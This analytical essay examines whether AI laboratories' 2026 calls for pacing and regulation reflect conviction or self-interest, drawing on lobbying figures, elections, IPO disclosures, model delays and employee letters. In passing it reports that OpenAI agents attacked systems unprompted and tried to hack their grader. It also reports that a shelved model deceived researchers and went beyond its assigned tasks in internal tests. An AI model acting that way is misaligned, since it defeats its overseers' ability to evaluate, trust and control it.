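Federal lobbying totals don't rise in step with revenue. The Next Web reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $1.2 million. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about $11.6 billion, so it spent about $170 on lobbying per million dollars of revenue. Nvidia sold $89 billion of data center products in nearly the same period, so even the higher estimate of its lobbying, nearly $3 million, is about $33 per million dollars of those sales. In the third quarter, the three companies' combined lobbying rose by 22%, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues each rose by nearly half.

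The companies and their executives have spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors one national framework for AI over separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, to support candidates who favor stronger safeguards. That donation equaled about ten quarters of Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections.

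Those opening sums leave out money that donors added later in the campaign, but they show that two laboratories with similar compute bills have links to opposite sides in the same elections. Brockman's case is especially awkward because he backed a fund that opposes strict state laws, then called for shared limits on AI in an essay he wrote with Altman. The positions are compatible if he wants one national or international rule. But the essay gives the government no role in enforcing its limits, so it would put very little in place of state laws.

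Anthropic's donation shows that it cares enough about these rules to spend money supporting them, but not why it cares. A company that wanted safer AI and a company that wanted rules to its own advantage would both support sympathetic candidates. The donation was also small for Anthropic, at about 0.03% of its present annual revenue. The election fund and the policy proposals involve some of the same people, since Amodei thanks Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps to lead Public First, for his comments on the June essay.

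### Does fear sell AI?

Critics say warnings about AI serve the laboratories by advertising their products, burdening their rivals and restricting open models. Jensen Huang has made versions of all three arguments. Some academics agree with the first one. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, called talk of AI improving itself a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Another skeptic, Giansiracusa, thinks the growing share of code written by AI proves only that the technology is useful.

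The timing makes the charge more plausible. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors it could eventually compete for $30 trillion of revenue. Someone who reads that AI may soon be able to take over the internet might reasonably conclude that the company building it will be worth a lot of money.

The charge fits some warnings better than others. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. That warns the public, but it is also effective advertising to anyone who wants to secure a computer network. The September essay focused on the OpenAI agents that had attacked systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the system grading them. That behavior would not appeal to an insurance company choosing an agent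 to sort its claims.

Amodei's main example was a rival's failure, which was convenient for Anthropic. But he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and that it would be a mistake to blame one company. A firm that only wanted publicity would emphasize its models' capabilities and avoid discussing whether they follow instructions.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the November plan, according to Parekh. That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value, or about twice its current annual revenue. The shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, so part of the rise may have been a rebound. If investors were responding to the plan, they either didn't expect Congress to pass it or didn't think it would hurt Anthropic.

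### Would the rules burden smaller rivals?

Sacks argues that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small, customized models that businesses are adopting. The objection to fixed costs is reasonable in general, but the proposed thresholds address much of it. A business that adapted a small model would fall below the compute threshold, and the June rules would exempt most start-ups because of their size, even if their models were large enough to be covered. Anthropic wrote this exemption into its own proposal, which counts against the idea that it wants to keep newcomers out.

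Companies just above the line would be worse off. If a license costs $20 million a year, as assumed earlier, a developer with $500 million of AI revenue would spend 4% of that revenue on compliance, compared with 0.03% for Anthropic. A start-up with no revenue but a $1 billion research budget would spend 2% of that budget. These costs wouldn't keep a well-funded company out of the market, but they would fall most heavily on the firms closest to challenging the leaders. Anthropic's proposed penalties, however, depend on worldwide revenue, so a fine of a given percentage would cost Alphabet or Microsoft many times more than it would cost Anthropic.

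The charge is strongest on open models. Companies that customize models often start with a large open one trained by someone else. The small company would be exempt, but the government could stop the large developer from releasing the original. Since nobody can recall an open model, officials would have reason to be stricter with it than with one that stays on a company's own computers. Anthropic sells access to its models without releasing them, so it would lose little from strict treatment of open models and might gain customers. That doesn't make the concern about open models false. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long warned that even small models can be dangerous if people can download and customize them.

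Other details of the November plan do not fit well with regulatory capture. An industry that helps write its own rules often asks for protection from lawsuits in return. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei rejected such protection, writing that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the law. He also asked that states be free to go further. Under these terms, Anthropic would answer to federal officials, state officials and courts.

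Critics could still point out that Anthropic became more supportive of binding rules as it became better able to afford them. In 2024 Amodei had mixed feelings about California's SB 1047 bill. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring disclosure, and by the end of 2026 Amodei wanted officials to be able to stop a training run. In early 2025 the company's revenue was running at about $2.3 billion a year, so compliance costs of $20 million would have taken almost 0.9% of it. The same costs would now take a share about 30 times smaller.

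Amodei gives a different reason for the change. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He cites Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the effort while serious risks were left out. Under either explanation, we would expect Anthropic to have asked for stricter rules over these years. We could distinguish the two if its revenue fell while the dangers grew, because Anthropic would then keep asking for expensive rules only if the dangers were its motive.

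Doubts about the laboratories' motives also don't settle what the rules should be. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf takes much the same view. Sacks and Noah both suspect the laboratories of serving themselves, but Sacks concludes that the government should reject their plan, while Noah concludes that it should write a better one.

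### The political price

If the laboratories' warnings are a lobbying strategy, it hasn't been very successful. Within two days, Trump rejected the idea of pacing and called its premise a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither he nor Congress was in a hurry to act. By late October, politicians in Washington saw the industry's leaders as a political liability, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, judged that the November plan was also received coolly outside Anthropic. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

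A president's anger can hurt a company that needs federal permission to export, sell to the government or build power supplies. Anthropic was already at odds with the administration, which wanted to curtail the state laws that Amodei defended, so he had reason to expect trouble when he wrote his first essay in September. By November he had seen the reaction, and he repeated his position in stronger terms. The second essay therefore deserves more credit than the first under the test of statements against interest. Altman and Musk deserve less credit because, as Grech noted at the time, neither had publicly defended the idea by 17 September, three days after Trump attacked it.

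The political risk had fallen by November, however. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and Democratic senators were preparing broad AI legislation, Parekh reports. A company that expects new rules has good reason to help write them, whatever it thinks of the current president.

Even in September, staying silent was risky for the industry. Voters disliked data centers, members of Congress wanted to be seen doing something about AI before the elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A laboratory that feared a ban could sincerely prefer almost any of Amodei's proposals to what it might otherwise get. That fear would lead it to support moderate rules and oppose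 a pause, as Amodei does, but so would his stated belief that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and let authoritarian states build it first.

### What insiders say about money

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", because a prize that large makes it hard for society to restrain the people pursuing it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. Quartz read the essay partly as an attempt to position Anthropic in the market. An executive who admits to a conflict of interest looks more trustworthy and risks little by admitting it. In the experiments with the motorcycle lawsuit, though, people who knew about the bias still thought it affected only their opponents.

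Amodei's answer to the trap is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic succeeds commercially by being careful and so pushes competitors to copy it. For example, he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

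If this account is right, Anthropic benefits from its reputation for safety because it attracts skilled people, who are in short supply in the industry. That supports the claim that caution serves Anthropic's interests, but gives no reason to think the caution is fake. It would also make Anthropic's incentives better than they first appear, at least for practices that outsiders can see. For example, a job candidate can easily check whether a laboratory publishes its test results, but not whether it trained its latest model too soon.

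Amodei also believes that the race to the top works best when the careful company is in the lead, though he acknowledges that leading speeds up the whole field. This theory is convenient for the head of a company with large compute bills, because it treats commercial success as a means of making AI safer. Mowshowitz doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile. He argues that others follow Anthropic in both races, and that even the "top" Anthropic is heading for falls far short of what safety requires.

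Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the objection more bluntly. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true.

### Were the employees speaking against their interest?

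In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people at leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It said every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior researchers at Google.

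In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote in his own comment that he wanted laboratories to begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

Many AI company employees receive part of their pay in shares, so a slowdown could cost them money. But the letter asked only for the ability to slow down, and each of its 1,171 signatures could have only a tiny effect. Suppose an employee owned shares worth $10 million, a slowdown would reduce their value by a fifth, and signing made a slowdown 0.1 percentage points more likely, which is a high estimate for one signature. Signing would then cost the employee $2,000 on average, which is probably less than many employees would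 pay for a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe.

Their shares also might not lose value. In the example of laboratories A and B, both earned more when they slowed down together, provided that customers didn't spend much less. An employee who expected this could sign the letter hoping to become richer. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which gives them another reason to care less about the share price. However, a founder who plans to fund good causes may still want as much money as possible to give.

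The signatures are better evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe. It would be hard to recruit more than a thousand employees into a marketing strategy, and many had nothing obvious to gain by signing. But the signatures overrepresent worried employees, because colleagues who disagree or don't care are less likely to sign a voluntary letter. The most informative signatures may be those from Meta. Its AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research, both signed in July, two months before their chief executive publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown.

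Some employees want to go much further than the letter. Shortly before Thanksgiving, VandeHei and Allen reported in Axios that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees were asking their own companies to give up sales and their competitive position, with no promise that competitors would do the same. If the companies agreed, the employees' own shares would be among the first things to lose value. The employees were also speaking to colleagues rather than to customers or Congress, so their fears are hard to explain as advertising.

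## Have companies slowed down when it cost them money?

The employees who wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop training new models were asking for something more expensive than another essay in favor of slowing down. A company can endorse a slower pace without losing customers. But it loses money, whether or not anyone believes its reasons, if it delays a model, refuses a contract, trains a smaller model than it could have, or cancels an order for compute.

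Even costly conduct needs careful reading, because caution can also pay. Suppose a delay costs a company *C* in lost sales but saves it *R* by sparing it an accident, a lawsuit or bad publicity. If the company delays anyway, the added safety must be worth more to it than

*C* − *R*

If a company accepts a delay that costs it $200 million and saves it $150 million, it has shown that it would give up at least $50 million for safety. If the same delay saves $250 million, it isn't evidence that the company would give up money for safety, because a company that cared only about profit would also have waited. A company that doesn't delay may still care about safety, since a delay may add very little safety while rivals continue.

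### Models held back and a contract refused

AI companies held back in several ways in 2026, though not always by choice.

| Decision | Date | Who decided | What it restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | February | Anthropic | Military and surveillance uses |
| Delaying Claude Mythos | Spring | Anthropic | Release |
| Withdrawing two advanced models | June | US Commerce Department | Customers' access |
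| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | September | OpenAI | Release |
| Waiting 14 days before a new model helps build the next | November | Anthropic | Use inside the company |

None of these was a smaller training run or a canceled compute order.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

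OpenAI has not published what this cost. Its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, so if the model would have raised them by 5%, each month without it cost about $210 million. If the missing model caused OpenAI's entire shortfall against its projections that quarter, the cost was about $1 billion a month, but competition could explain much of the shortfall.

The wait was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back. Few businesses want an agent that deceives them, and a bad incident would have been especially embarrassing because Altman had endorsed pacing only two weeks earlier. The test results are the simplest explanation for the decision. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up some sales without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but not that it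 would hold back a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

Anthropic's main example is its delay of Claude Mythos, the model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. In October, AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of ways Anthropic fell short of its principles. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that included the Mythos delay and strict filters on biology questions, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list. Anthropic adopted the filters after worrying results in trials of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Amodei called both decisions very costly but gave no figure for either.

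A chip shortage would have made delaying Mythos cheaper, because a company loses less by holding back a model it can't serve to everyone. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had underestimated how much compute it would need. Nobody has shown that this is why Anthropic waited, and Amodei pointed out that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

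The Pentagon dispute is harder to explain by commercial interest. Anthropic refused terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

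The military contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.3% of Anthropic's present annual revenue. The designation could cost far more, and Anthropic warned investors that it might lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Anthropic may not have foreseen this penalty when it refused, but it kept to its position after the potential losses became clearer. Refusing the Pentagon may also have won it some customers and recruits. Even so, this is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial loss on principle. It doesn't show that Anthropic is willing to slow down, because the refusal restricted what the military could do with the models and didn't affect how quickly Anthropic improved them.

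The withdrawal in June is even weaker evidence of Anthropic's caution, because the government required it. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

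The order does show roughly what a short delay costs. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day that quarter. If a tenth of its sales depended on the two models, losing them for 19 days cost about $240 million. Its revenue still grew by almost half in the following quarter. A leading laboratory can apparently lose its best models for a few weeks and recover quickly, so a voluntary delay of that length would be a fairly small sacrifice.

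### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

A company can also show how much it is willing to give up by promising in advance to stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The commitment didn't depend on what other laboratories did.

Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. According to Memorandum, a newsletter, Anthropic would now pause only if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company also replaced the old commitment with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and a set of safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry.

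The requirement to be in the lead matters a lot when the race is close. If two laboratories had equally capable models and both followed this rule, neither would count as the leader, so neither would have to pause, however dangerous the models became.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competitive pressure when he told TIME magazine that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". He argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would change who led the race without making the world safer.

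Investors may have influenced the decision, but the only evidence is the timing. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, and its investors might well have preferred that it not promise to pause training. The Pentagon dispute also came to a head that month, but the Pentagon's demands concerned how it could use the models, not whether Anthropic would pause training.

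Anthropic did not claim that AI had become less dangerous. According to Scientific American, it warned on 4 June that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt development. Its condition was that several well-funded laboratories in several countries agree to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). This fits Kaplan's reasoning in February. A laboratory that never intended to pause would say the same thing, because it could expect such an agreement to be very hard to reach.

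Other laboratories had already made their commitments depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such relaxation and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

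Google DeepMind's position helps separate the effect of competition from that of compute bills. Its parent, Alphabet, has a large advertising business and owns its data centers, so DeepMind doesn't have to sell its next model to pay for rented compute. It still faces the same prisoner's dilemma as the other two laboratories. If it also hesitates to accept limits that its competitors haven't, dependence on rented compute can't fully explain Anthropic's change.

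In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a writer using the name CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to slow down later. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI that it thinks it can control, and would then use its lead to do safety research before going further. That would explain a rule under which only the leader pauses. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then, and a laboratory can't do much safety research in a month. The theory is also hard to test now, because a laboratory that planned to pause in 2028 would behave the same way as one that never planned to.

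Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't think a lab is excused because its rivals won't cooperate (So8res 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). He isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less carefully. But he argues that anyone who does must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, Anthropic's work for a binding agreement matters more than whether it pauses alone.

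### What Anthropic told its investors

In its October prospectus, Anthropic had to explain its plans to people who could sue it over misleading statements. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, so that it sounds as much as possible like a normal business. Journalists were struck more by how much Anthropic disclosed. The prospectus has over 90 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

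Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best models. It added that their capabilities might then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, Mills reported. Anthropic also warned that it might be unable to train competitive models without enough compute, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

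Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, according to Nolan. Calvin reported that Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks. A model with hidden flaws could therefore weaken the research meant to find them, a risk Anthropic also warned investors about.

The claim that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research is Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the prospectus, which probably uses milder wording. But if he is right about the plan, the September call was for the industry to slow the process on which Anthropic's business depends. The call could therefore be costly for Anthropic, or Anthropic may expect the limits to be loose enough to live with.

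The prospectus documents commercial pressure on Anthropic to keep improving its models. It doesn't show that this pressure changed any particular safety decision.

One of the financial warnings describes a risk that could limit Anthropic's freedom to slow down. If the company failed to meet certain obligations, it could also default on other agreements, which might force it to repay debts early and cause it to lose access to compute. Anthropic is far from that point, with more than $200 billion in cash after its share offering. But if its cash ran low later in the decade, it would have to consider how cutting back on one supplier could affect its agreements with the others.

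### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

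The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*), so they are unlikely to share a single motive. A few have their own commercial interests. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, a site for open models, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. Strict rules on open models could hurt the company.

The first charge is broadly accurate, since Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while using its models to do more and more of its research. Anthropic's rivals are racing too, as the introduction to the statement acknowledges. The signers single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company, so they are complaining more about hypocrisy than about which laboratory is most dangerous. CA23, who is also critical of Anthropic, thinks its models are better behaved than OpenAI's and that it has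 probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is a strange word for a change that a senior executive defended in TIME.

The charge about lobbying gained support in October, when a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked. A leaked draft can show what a company asks for in private. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

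Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. His November proposals on state law and on blocking training were tougher than the private draft from a few weeks earlier. Criticism may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been an attempt to write something Congress would pass. Which explanation is right would be easier to judge if Anthropic published its next draft and lobbied for the same text in private.

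Amodei's reply to Calvin in October had already covered most of what the signers said. He defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility and argued that the past year's costly decisions far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. He also mentioned a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of all its shares, the gift was worth about $75 billion at the offering price, far more than any of the delays is likely to have cost. But giving away shares doesn't slow development, and it makes the fund another owner that gains when the company grows.

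In the November essay, published after the statement, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a unilateral promise of a sort, made nine months after the company removed its formal one. But the company alone would judge whether it could build AI safely, and the experiments with the motorcycle lawsuit suggest how a large stake could affect that judgment.

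### Orders and releases after September

Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models and buying compute after Amodei's essay and Altman's endorsement. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within about two weeks of the endorsement, Gangwar reported, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These releases didn't break a promise, because Altman had agreed to coordinate the pace with others, not to limit OpenAI alone.

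Anthropic's disclosed compute commitments rose by at least $150 billion between the October prospectus and 10 November. The totals don't show when Anthropic signed each contract, and they may not count the same kinds of agreement, so part of the increase may predate the September essay. When Calvin criticized Anthropic over $500 billion of compute deals, Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. His reply wouldn't cover any deals signed since then.

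Chip buyers more broadly show no sign of cutting back either. In November, Nvidia still expected its sales to grow in the following quarter. But customers plan chip purchases long in advance, so even a sincere change of policy in September would hardly have affected deliveries by January.

Contracts explain only part of Anthropic's continued buying, because it could have let its short-term compute lapse within months.

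But it may have needed those chips for its customers. Suppose a laboratory uses 80 units of compute for research and 20 for customers, then increases its total from 100 to 150. If customers' use triples to 60, research gets 90 units, an increase of 12.5%. If customers' use only doubles to 40, research gets 110, an increase of 37.5%. Purchases alone don't show whether a laboratory is expanding its research compute slowly or quickly.

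Even the amount of compute used for research can be a misleading measure of whether a company has slowed down, because safety research uses the same chips. A laboratory that moved a third of its research compute from making models more capable to testing and controlling them would slow down considerably without canceling anything. Amodei's list of sacrifices includes no such shift, and Calvin's list includes heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei did not dispute that spending but described it, like the compute deals, as ordinary business from before his call.

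Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts will be the first to cover a full quarter after the essay. If they show research compute growing much more slowly than compute for customers, that would be some evidence of restraint, unless a chip shortage forced the choice.
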